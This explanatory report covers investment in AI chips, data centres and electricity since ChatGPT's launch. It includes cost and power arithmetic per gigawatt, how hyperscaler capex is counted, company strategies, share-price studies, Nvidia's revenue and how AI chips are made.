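# Investment in AI chips, data centres and electricity since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022

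## What AI computing capacity consists of and how spending on it is counted

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure is spending on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the data centres that house the chips, and the electricity supply that powers both. It rose steeply after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The largest spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the parent of Facebook). Analysts call them hyperscalers because they run data centres at the largest scale, and some counts also include the software company Oracle. The first four spent about $416 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual review by a technology blog. Other totals for the same year differ by tens of billions of dollars, mostly because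 analysts define the spending differently.

These companies are buying calculating capacity, which the industry calls compute. AI developers want more of it partly because larger training runs have produced better models. Training creates a model from data, and the compute used to train the most advanced models grows about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a recent run of this kind takes around 10^26 calculations, and that the experiments and failed attempts before it take many times more. Developers also need compute for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, and AI agents that write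 software use far more compute per request than a chatbot does. Better chips and software keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability, but so far bigger models and more customers have outweighed the savings.

### From the chip to the power plant

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, the leading supplier, sells graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon designs its own Trainium chips. Because these chips differ considerably in speed, analysts often measure a mixed stock of them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one H100, an Nvidia GPU.

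AI chips are installed in servers, which are mounted in racks. Nvidia's GB200 rack holds 18 thin servers, called compute trays, according to the company's *Hardware* guide. Each tray has four GPUs and two conventional processors (CPUs), so the rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine switch trays connect the GPUs so they can exchange data and work on one task. Power shelves convert the building's alternating current into direct current at about 50 volts, and a metal bar distributes it to the trays. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the processors cools them, while fans cool the networking and storage parts.

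The whole rack draws about 120 kilowatts (kW). A rack in a data centre without AI equipment commonly draws about 10 kW, according to Epoch AI. Air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so the liquid coolant passes its heat to water, which flows to large refrigeration machines (chillers) outdoors. Some chillers use a second loop of water that evaporates in a cooling tower, while others save water by blowing outside air over their coils. The building also holds the switches that join many racks into one cluster, and standby power, usually from diesel generators, in case the main supply fails. The plans for one of the data centres serving the AI developer Anthropic include 238 diesel generators.

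Outside the building, a substation lowers the voltage of the transmission line to a level the site can distribute. The electricity comes from the public grid, power plants on the site, or both. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, for instance, was to start with gas turbines on site and add a grid connection as the site grew.

Each step in this chain adds to the power the site must secure. Epoch AI estimates that in a GB200 data centre at peak operation, the servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their GPUs alone. All the computing equipment, including the switches between racks, draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole facility draws 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. Multiplying these ratios gives 2.44 watts at the site for every watt used by the GPUs. About 41% of the power goes to the GPUs, 22% to the rest of the servers, 9% to other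 computing equipment, and the remainder to cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

The phrase "a one-gigawatt data centre" is ambiguous. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the demand of a million American homes. The figure may refer to IT power, which is the electrical capacity available to servers, storage and networking, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and other building loads. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) explains that "power capacity" may mean the computing load a facility can serve or the size of the grid connection its owner has requested, which includes a safety margin. The report estimates that data centres use, on average, only about half of their connection capacity.

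A related measure, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment. Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate an average of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI in 2024, against 1.45 for all US data centres. The AI figure is much lower than Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 because it covers energy over a whole year, while the 1.4 compares power at maximum load. A site with 1 GW of IT equipment may therefore need a supply of 1.4 GW, but over the year it will use only about 14.5% more energy than the equipment does.

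The rack's power draw also gives an estimate of how many chips a gigawatt can run. At 120 kW each, 1 GW of IT power would feed 8,300 racks if nothing else needed electricity. Dividing by 1.14 to account for the equipment outside the racks leaves about 7,300 racks, or 526,000 GPUs. The server maker Supermicro lists the operating power of its version of the 72-GPU rack as 125 to 135 kW. At the top of that range, the number falls to 468,000 GPUs, so half a million is a fair round figure. If the gigawatt is facility power, the same arithmetic gives 330,000 to 380,000.

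### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical data centre that a US hyperscaler owns and operates. The site is hypothetical, with 1 GW of IT power, only GB200 racks and all its electricity from the grid. Many of the inputs are American averages, so real costs will vary with location, design and tax treatment. The estimated cost is about $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion for the site. In an earlier version, for a 100-megawatt data centre with older H100 servers, the estimate was $10.8 million per megawatt.

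By far the largest part of this is the cost of the assets themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to the building, cooling and electrical equipment, construction labour and land. Since 1 GW of servers implies 1.14 GW of IT power, the cost per gigawatt of IT power is lower, at roughly $38.6 billion, with $26.3 billion for hardware and $12.3 billion for the rest. That non-hardware cost, equivalent to $12.3 million per megawatt, is close to the construction costs listed for Dallas, Atlanta and Virginia in *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review by engineers at Aalborg University in Denmark, which range from $10 million to $12 million per megawatt.

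To compare a one-off purchase with a yearly bill, Epoch AI multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor:

r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

Here r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and n is the number of years the asset lasts. The factor is the fixed yearly payment that repays one dollar, with interest, by the end of year n. Mortgage payments follow the same formula. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility, which lasts longer. For example, a return of 6.5% would give 0.24 over five years and 0.13 over eleven. Land does not wear out, so Epoch AI treats it separately and counts only the return the money spent on it could have earned elsewhere.

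Applying these factors to the capital costs above gives the following approximate breakdown for 1 GW of IT power.

| Part | Capital cost | Factor | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26.3 billion | 0.24 | $6.3 billion |
| Building, cooling, electrical equipment, land | $12.3 billion | 0.13 | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity | none | none | $0.6 billion |

The rows already add up to $8.5 billion without maintenance, staff, taxes and water. The capital costs come from a separate Epoch AI estimate and are evidently a little higher than the model's own inputs. The proportions are still clear enough, with computing hardware making up around three quarters of the total.

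The result depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Smith and colleagues use five years as their central assumption for AI servers and also test four, citing reports of early failures in some deployments and of machines running well past five years in others. Investors disagree about the right number, which directly affects whether the spending can pay for itself.

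The electricity row is the product of four of the model's inputs and the 8,760 hours in a year. The inputs are the IT power, a PUE of 1.14, an average utilisation of 71% and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is an average of industrial prices across the states where developers are building.

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7,090 gigawatt-hours, or 7.1 terawatt-hours (TWh)

7.1 TWh × 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour ≈ $0.59 billion

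That is about 7% of the yearly cost. The utilisation rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI averaged four estimates to get it, and Smith and colleagues found little measured data on how heavily AI servers are used. They assume that in 2030 servers doing inference will use only 20% of their computing capability on average, while those doing training will use 80%, and that an idle AI server still draws a fifth of its rated power. Even a site that ran at full power every hour of the year would pay $0.83 billion for electricity, less than a tenth of its total cost.

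An owner can tolerate expensive electricity far more easily than a delay in getting it. If the price of power doubled, the site's yearly cost would rise by $590 million. If the finished site, with its racks installed, had to wait for power, the owner would bear about $660 million of capital cost every month, more than a full year of doubled prices would add, and have no computing to sell. An owner who can postpone the chips or install them elsewhere would lose less, perhaps $130 million a month for the empty building. Neither monthly figure includes the revenue that the site would have earned.

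Ostrovsky concludes that operators who are prepared to pay for chips can probably pay for power as well. Delays are harder to solve with money. According to Song and colleagues, a data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while grid works take 5 to 10 years. The Information, a technology news outlet, has also reported delays from gas turbines, water-cooling systems and local permits, and notes that each delay raises a site's cost and makes it harder to earn a return.

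Other published costs per gigawatt run from $35 billion to $60 billion. The lowest is an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein, reported by Investing.com in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein puts a GB200 rack at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. GPUs account for 39% of the total cost, and Nvidia's gross profit for about 29%. At that price, $35 billion would buy about 5,900 racks, which at 120 kW each would draw only 0.71 GW. Bernstein's gigawatt therefore seems to be facility power, which includes cooling and losses. Epoch AI's figure per gigawatt of facility power is close to $30 billion.

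Nvidia has put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein attributes this figure to Nvidia looking ahead to later chips, whose racks will cost more. Consistent with that, the chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn, Young Liu, expects a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the GB200's, to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That includes 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Foxconn puts electricity at $1.3 billion a year, more than twice the figure in Epoch AI's model, but expects annual depreciation of the hardware to be six times the electricity bill.

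### How companies count the spending

Companies record most of this money as capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on assets that last for years, such as servers, buildings and power equipment. None of the large companies publishes the share of its capex that goes to AI, though their executives attribute the growth in capex to AI on calls with investors. Analysts generally work from the company-wide totals.

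The narrowest measure is cash capex, the money that a company pays for property and equipment during the period. It excludes assets obtained through a finance lease, a long lease that accounting rules treat much like buying the asset with borrowed money. The asset and the debt go onto the balance sheet at the start, but the company pays little cash at signing. By Platformonomics' count, finance leases made up $29 billion of Microsoft's $118 billion total in 2025, so charts that leave them out understate its spending by about a quarter. Cash capex also lags behind deliveries. At the end of 2025, Amazon had received more than $10 billion of infrastructure that it had not yet paid for.

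Companies define "capex" differently when they quote it to investors. Epoch AI's review of their filings found that Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment it has not yet paid for. Meta includes repayments on existing finance leases but not the value of new ones, while Alphabet and Oracle report only cash purchases. To get a consistent series, Epoch AI adds up cash purchases and new finance leases for all five companies from their reports to the US securities regulator, though for Meta and Oracle it has to infer the new leases from other entries. The series leaves out operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rental, so it understates the capacity the companies control.

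Some large projects add little to the capex of the companies that use them. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana belongs to a separate company, in which Meta holds a 20% stake. Meta's payments for using the data centres will count as operating expenses.

Differences between fiscal and calendar years also cause confusion. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its "fiscal 2026" covers July 2025 to June 2026, though its quarters coincide with calendar quarters. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so its quarters don't line up, and Epoch AI assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. For instance, the quarter from September to November 2025 counts as the last quarter of 2025.

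Amazon's capital expenditure (capex) was $134.7 billion in 2025, of which its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $96.5 billion. Most of the other $38 billion went to the retail business, including its warehouses and delivery vehicles, and some went to a satellite network. Platformonomics calls treating the whole amount as data-centre spending the most common error in discussions of Amazon's capex.

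These choices considerably change the total for a single year. The second, third and fourth rows below subtract the items just described from Platformonomics' total. The last row is from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*.

| What the count for 2025 includes | Total |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, with finance leases | $416 billion |
| The same, without Microsoft's finance leases | $387 billion |
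| The same as the first row, with only AWS from Amazon | $378 billion |
| Both subtractions | $349 billion |
| The four companies and Oracle, cash purchases and new finance leases | nearly $500 billion |

Oracle may not explain the whole gap between the first row and the last. For example, Platformonomics describes Google as the only one of the four companies that uses no finance leases, whereas Epoch AI includes new finance leases that Alphabet has reported since 2024.

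Capex reduces a company's cash and its profit at different times. Operating cash flow is the cash that the business produces before any investment, and free cash flow is what remains after cash capex. Epoch AI leaves finance leases out of this comparison because they bring future payments and little immediate outlay. A purchase reduces free cash flow at once and in full, but it reduces profit gradually through depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years in which the company expects to use it. In the 1 GW example, the owner pays $26.3 billion for computing hardware at or near the start. If it spreads that cost equally over five years, its reported profit is about $5.3 billion lower in each of those years. (The $6.3 billion in the earlier table is larger because it includes a return for lenders and shareholders, which depreciation leaves out.) A company that buys more hardware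 every year can therefore report rising profits while its free cash flow shrinks towards zero, and depreciation on those purchases then lowers its profits for years after it has paid for them.

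## From November 2022: technology companies reorganise around AI

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the largest technology companies were cutting costs. They had hired heavily during the pandemic, expecting online business to keep growing at the same rate, but growth had slowed. On 9 November, Meta announced the first mass layoff in its history, of about 11,000 people, or 13% of its staff. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told employees, "I got this wrong, and I take responsibility for that" (Michigan Public, 2022). In January 2023, Amazon announced cuts of about 18,000 jobs, Microsoft about 10,000 and Alphabet about 12,000.

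Meta was in the weakest position. For the third quarter of 2022, Meta (2022) reported revenue of $27.7 billion, 4% less than a year earlier, and an operating profit of $5.7 billion, down from $10.4 billion. Free cash flow fell from $9.5 billion to $173 million. Its shares traded at around $100, down from more than $300 a year earlier, according to DW's *Meta cuts 11,000 jobs, Mark Zuckerberg apologizes to staff*. Critics pointed to Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and software for what Zuckerberg calls the metaverse. The division lost $9.4 billion in the first nine months of the year.

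But those losses came largely from salaries and development work, and do not explain Meta's capex. Its quarterly purchases of property and equipment had more than doubled in a year, from $4.3 billion to $9.4 billion. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call* (2022), Zuckerberg attributed the surge largely to AI infrastructure, mainly for the systems that choose which posts, short videos and advertisements each user sees. Five weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta said it planned to spend $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023, including principal payments on finance leases, and expected AI to account for nearly all of the increase over 2022.

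### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, when it invested $1 billion (O'Brien, *Microsoft announces major investment in artificial intelligence startup OpenAI*, 2023). On 23 January 2023, five days after announcing its layoffs, Microsoft made public a third and much larger investment, giving the amount only as "multibillion dollar" (Microsoft, 2023). AIwire's *Microsoft Solidifies Multi-year, Multi-billion Investment in OpenAI* (2023) cited earlier reports that Microsoft wanted to invest $10 billion.

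Under the agreement, Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, remained the exclusive provider of computing for OpenAI's research, its products and the services it sold to software developers. Some of Microsoft's investment would therefore come back to it as payment for computing. Microsoft also promised to build more supercomputers for OpenAI and gained the right to put OpenAI's models into its own products.

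Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and its browser, Edge, in February 2023, and in March it announced Copilot, an assistant for Word, Excel and the other Office programs. It began selling Copilot to large businesses that November for $30 per user a month. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, to run a new division called Microsoft AI, which took over Bing, Edge and the consumer version of Copilot.

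Microsoft's exclusivity ended in January 2025 because OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was willing to build for it. Microsoft instead received a right of first refusal, which let it match any rival's offer of new capacity. By then Microsoft was reconsidering some of its own plans. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company was slowing or pausing early-stage projects, including data centres in Ohio, after what Noelle Walsh, the head of its cloud operations, called the largest infrastructure expansion in its history.

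Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025. In exchange, according to OpenAI's published terms, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The companies revised the contract again in April 2026. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they still normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but OpenAI can also license them to others. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue.

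Microsoft still earns a great deal from OpenAI. Its revenue from the company was $24.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion at that date, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. TecStudio's *Microsoft revela receita de US$ 10 bilhões com OpenAI em um trimestre* (2026) reported $10 billion for a single quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft does not disclose its profit on these sales. It has also begun to compete with OpenAI. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, described the advanced models that Microsoft had developed itself.

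### Google

Google had done more AI research than Microsoft, but it also had more to lose from chatbots. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the model design that ChatGPT uses, and had built conversational models that Google held back from general release. Most of its profit came from advertisements beside search results, and people might stop looking at those results if a chatbot answered their questions directly.

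In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", a report that SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) summarised on 22 December. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* added that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned several departments to build AI prototypes and products before a conference expected in May. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reported that he had also brought the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back into discussions of AI strategy. All three accounts rely on the Times's reporting. Pichai later said he had not issued a code red himself.

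Google's public moves fit the account. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Promotional material for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March.

On 20 April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain, which was part of its research division, and DeepMind, a London company. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to The Next Web, and had let it work largely on its own. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis became head of the combined unit. Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Brain, became chief scientist, and his first task was to lead work on a series of large models that Google later named Gemini.

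Hassabis told staff in a memo (Google DeepMind, 2023) that he wanted the merger to speed up work, simplify decisions and give researchers from both laboratories the computing power for the next generation of models. Two laboratories training separate flagship models would have had to divide the company's chips between them. Hassabis did not mention OpenAI, but *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) called the merger Alphabet's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. By December 2025, OpenAI was under pressure from Google. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a code red of his own as Gemini gained ground.

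### Meta

Meta began halting data centre construction two weeks after ChatGPT's release. It cancelled a 2.4 billion kroner ($342 million) contract, signed that August, for two new data centres in Odense, Denmark, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Meta Stops Planned $342 Million Data Center Expansion in Denmark* (2022). It then paused a 900,000-square-foot building in Temple, Texas, and a 2.5-million-square-foot campus in Huntsville, Alabama. GlobeSt (2022) reported that Meta denied it was cutting costs and said that it had to redesign the sites for AI.

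The trade publication DCD found that Meta was reworking some of the 11 projects it had under development. A spokesman, Peter Münster, said large-scale AI work needs "a different type of data center" from those that run the company's ordinary online services. The new buildings would use liquid cooling.

Despite the timing, ChatGPT probably did not prompt the redesign, because Meta had already presented the liquid-cooled design in October. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Rethinks its Data Center Design for an AI-Powered Future* linked the change to Zuckerberg's plans for the metaverse. It is harder to explain why Meta made the change so suddenly, since DCD had expected a gradual transition. Whatever Meta said about costs, it had almost no free cash flow, which was also an obvious reason to stop paying contractors for buildings it no longer wanted.

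Meta turned to generative AI, which produces text and images, in February 2023. Zuckerberg brought teams from across the company into one product group to work on it, and Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers in the same week. Meta also kept its virtual reality budget. In October 2023, Meta (2023) still expected losses at Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, to grow that year, even though it had lowered its forecast of total expenses to $87–89 billion, from the $96–101 billion it had planned a year earlier.

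Meta carried out a larger reorganisation in 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed developers. In June it agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. It put its AI teams under Wang in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offered very large pay packages to researchers at rival companies. In its report on Altman's memo, Fortune said dozens of leading researchers had left OpenAI, some of them for Meta.

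### Amazon, Apple, Oracle and xAI

Amazon started without a prominent chatbot or a partner like OpenAI. In April 2023, its cloud business, AWS, announced Bedrock, a service for using models from Amazon and several other developers. This allowed AWS to sell computing even to businesses that preferred another developer's model.

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, a developer founded by former OpenAI staff. It initially paid $1.25 billion and paid the rest by March 2024, then added another $4 billion in November 2024. Anthropic made AWS its main cloud provider and agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chip. Like Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, the arrangement gave the investor a large customer for its data centres. It also gave Amazon a demanding user for Trainium, which had few others. Google also invested in Anthropic.

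In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, while OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS, according to Index.vn. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had complained in a memo that the partnership with Microsoft limited OpenAI's reach among business customers, many of whom use other clouds. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reported at the end of July that Amazon had completed the investment and held about 5% of OpenAI. Amazon had also put its AI models and chip design under one executive, Peter DeSantis, in December 2025.

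Apple is the exception among the largest technology companies, with total capital expenditure of about $11 billion in fiscal 2023 and $13 billion in fiscal 2025. It sells devices and has no cloud business through which to rent out spare AI capacity. It runs small models on its phones and computers and has relied on other companies for larger ones. In June 2024 it announced that its assistant, Siri, would be able to pass questions to ChatGPT, and in January 2026 it agreed to base its future models on Google's Gemini.

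Oracle had made its money from database software and was a minor cloud provider when demand for AI chips took off. It began renting large clusters of them to AI developers, and in 2024 OpenAI became a customer, at first through an arrangement with Microsoft. In September 2025 Oracle promoted Clay Magouyrk, who ran its cloud infrastructure, to be one of two chief executives. By 2026 it was building data centres for OpenAI, including sites in the Stargate project. This business made Oracle dependent on OpenAI's prospects. Oracle's shares fell about 3% after a report that OpenAI's finance chief doubted whether revenue could support OpenAI's expansion plans (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

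Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, started a competitor called xAI in 2023. The company released its chatbot, Grok, that November. In 2024 it turned a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into an AI data centre. Brook and Sainz (2024) reported that December, in *Meta will build a $10 billion AI data center in Louisiana*, that Musk was already expanding the site. xAI merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in February 2026 and became one of the largest owners of AI chips.

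### How much of this ChatGPT caused

The order of events supports part of the claim, made in many accounts, that ChatGPT set off the whole investment boom. One such account, heise online's *Big Tech 2025*, describes the launch as the trigger of a chain reaction that ran from rising capital spending to large orders for Nvidia's chips.

Several of the important commitments predate ChatGPT's launch. Google had used its TPU chips in its data centres since 2015, and Amazon had announced Trainium in 2020. Also in 2020, Microsoft said that a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI ranked among the world's five largest. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's machines, so this earlier investment helped to produce ChatGPT. The two companies' deal of January 2023 was at most partly a reaction to the launch, because the Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022 that they were in advanced talks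 about more funding.

ChatGPT more clearly changed how urgently the companies pursued AI and what they wanted it for. Before November 2022, Meta was buying AI servers to recommend videos and place advertisements, and Google had several conversational models but no date for releasing one. Within five months of ChatGPT's launch, both had created new organisations for generative AI. Google reportedly reassigned staff within weeks of the launch, and the New York Times tied that move directly to ChatGPT.

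How much later this would have happened without ChatGPT is a matter of judgement. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. A public demonstration of what such models could do was probably coming in 2023 anyway. ChatGPT's most plausible effect on strategy was therefore to bring the competition forward, perhaps by months, and make it harder for cautious companies to wait.

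Another test is an event study, which compares the return on a company's shares around an event with the return expected from the shares' usual relation to the market. The difference, called the abnormal return, is an estimate of what investors thought the event was worth.

Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, applied the method to Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Neither the release of ChatGPT nor Microsoft's investments in OpenAI had a statistically significant effect on any of the five companies' shares. Microsoft's shares rose significantly when it added OpenAI's technology to Bing and Edge, as did Apple's when Apple added it to the iPhone's software. Investors apparently saw more value in OpenAI's models when they were part of products that already had users. But the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that there was none, because ordinary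 daily movements could easily hide a 1% change in Microsoft's shares, which was worth almost $20 billion at the time.

*Market Dynamics in Response to AI Breakthroughs* (2024) reports a different result for a broader group of 20 leading AI-related companies. Their shares returned 3.94% around ChatGPT's release, with a t-statistic of 3.07. (This is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat values above about 2 as significant.) The return was larger for GPT-4, at 6.66%. By 2024, when the study appeared, it was clear which companies had done well out of AI, so a sample of leading ones may overstate what investors believed in 2022.

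The most careful of these studies concerns companies that might use AI rather than those that build it. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) used a language model to judge which of 19,265 work tasks in 923 occupations ChatGPT could help people do more effectively. They combined the results into a score for each occupation, and then for each listed US company according to the jobs its employees held. They sorted the companies into five groups by score and followed their shares from 30 November to 14 December 2022.

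The most exposed group earned 0.44 percentage points a day more than the least exposed, which adds up to almost 5% over the two weeks. The gap remained when the researchers compared companies within the same industry, and when they left out the technology sector. Over the first four months it reached 9%, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Eisfeldt and her co-authors attribute the gain mainly to investors' expectation that these companies could replace some labour with software.

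Other news could also have moved share prices in those two weeks. On the day ChatGPT was released, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve signalled smaller increases in interest rates, and the American stock market rose about 3%. Eisfeldt and colleagues control for market-wide movements and several other common influences on share prices, which removes much of the effect of other news, but perhaps not all of it.

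Investors were also selective about later announcements. Mirova's *A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices* summarises a study by Marcin Pietrzak of regulatory reports that American companies filed between January and May 2023. For 23 of the 59 reports that mentioned ChatGPT, the company's share price moved significantly on the same day or the next. Chance alone would produce about six such moves at the usual significance threshold, so the effect is probably real, although most of the reports had no significant effect.

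### Capital spending in 2022 and 2023

The four companies' financial reports show no jump in capex in 2023, so ChatGPT did not set off an immediate building boom. The table gives their cash purchases of property and equipment by calendar year, excluding finance leases. Microsoft's figures are sums of calendar quarters.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $64 billion | $53 billion |
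| Microsoft | $25 billion | $35 billion |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $32 billion |
| Meta | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| Total | $151 billion | $147 billion |

The total fell by about 3% because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses and delivery after expanding too fast in the pandemic. The other three companies together spent 8% more than in 2022, and all of that increase came from Microsoft and Alphabet.

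Technology companies changed what they invested in more than how much they invested. There are no published figures for AI's share, so the evidence comes from what the companies told investors. Alphabet forecast in February 2023 that its total investment would stay about level, with more for servers and data centres and less for offices. Amazon expected to spend less on warehouses and transport and more on its cloud business, AWS, partly for generative AI.

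Meta spent $28 billion on capital expenditure in 2023, including principal payments on finance leases, which was $6 billion less than the bottom of the range it had forecast before ChatGPT's launch. It attributed the lower figure to cheaper data-centre designs, savings on non-AI servers, and delays to projects and deliveries that pushed some spending into 2024.

Flat spending in 2023 doesn't show that the companies' plans were flat, partly because new buildings take years and Nvidia could not make enough AI chips to fill its orders. The annual totals also don't show how spending rose during the year. Microsoft's cash purchases rose from $6.6 billion in the first quarter to $9.7 billion in the last, and Alphabet's from $6.3 billion to $11.0 billion.

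## From 2023: the shortage of AI chips and the growth of supply

The shift in spending appeared in Nvidia's sales well before it appeared in the hyperscalers' totals. On 24 May 2023, Nvidia (2023) forecast revenue of $11 billion for its next quarter, about 50% more than analysts expected. Revenue in the quarter just ended was $7.19 billion, 13% less than a year earlier, because sales of graphics cards for gaming had fallen by 38%. But revenue from data centres, which includes nearly all sales of its AI chips, was a record $4.28 billion. Nvidia's shares jumped 25%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for First Quarter Fiscal 2024* (2023).

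Nvidia's data-centre revenue has risen every year since. Epoch AI has compiled the figures up to October 2025, and later figures are in Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) and its other reports. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January.

| Period | Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (February 2022 to January 2023) | $15.0 billion |
| Fiscal 2024 | $47.5 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 | $115.3 billion |
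| Fiscal 2026 | about $194 billion |
| First three quarters of fiscal 2027 (to October 2026) | $271.8 billion |

In the latest of these quarters, ended 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 25 times as much as in the quarter it reported in May 2023. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8%. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, which is a week longer than usual, and a lower gross margin of 71% to 72%. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year.

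### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their chips and pay other companies to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. It builds the circuits in layers on a silicon wafer, prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and cuts the wafer into dies. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines.

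SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack memory dies and run connections vertically through the stack, so the memory can deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

TSMC then joins processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. The silicon layer sits on a substrate, a small board that links the package to the rest of the server. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* describes one package of Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, as two large processor dies and eight stacks of 12 memory dies, which makes 98 dies in total. A fault found late can waste all of them. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026)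 lists faulty output and the cost of scrapping it among the drawbacks of CoWoS.

Manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro build the finished packages into servers, and Nvidia sells some complete servers itself. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor die roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before.

Adding capacity takes far longer. A new factory for processor or memory dies typically takes two to three years to build, equip and test before it produces in volume, and ASML can build only a limited number of EUV machines a year. The owner has to commit billions of dollars without knowing what demand will be when the factory opens. Memory makers had particular reason to be careful because a glut had caused them heavy losses in 2023.

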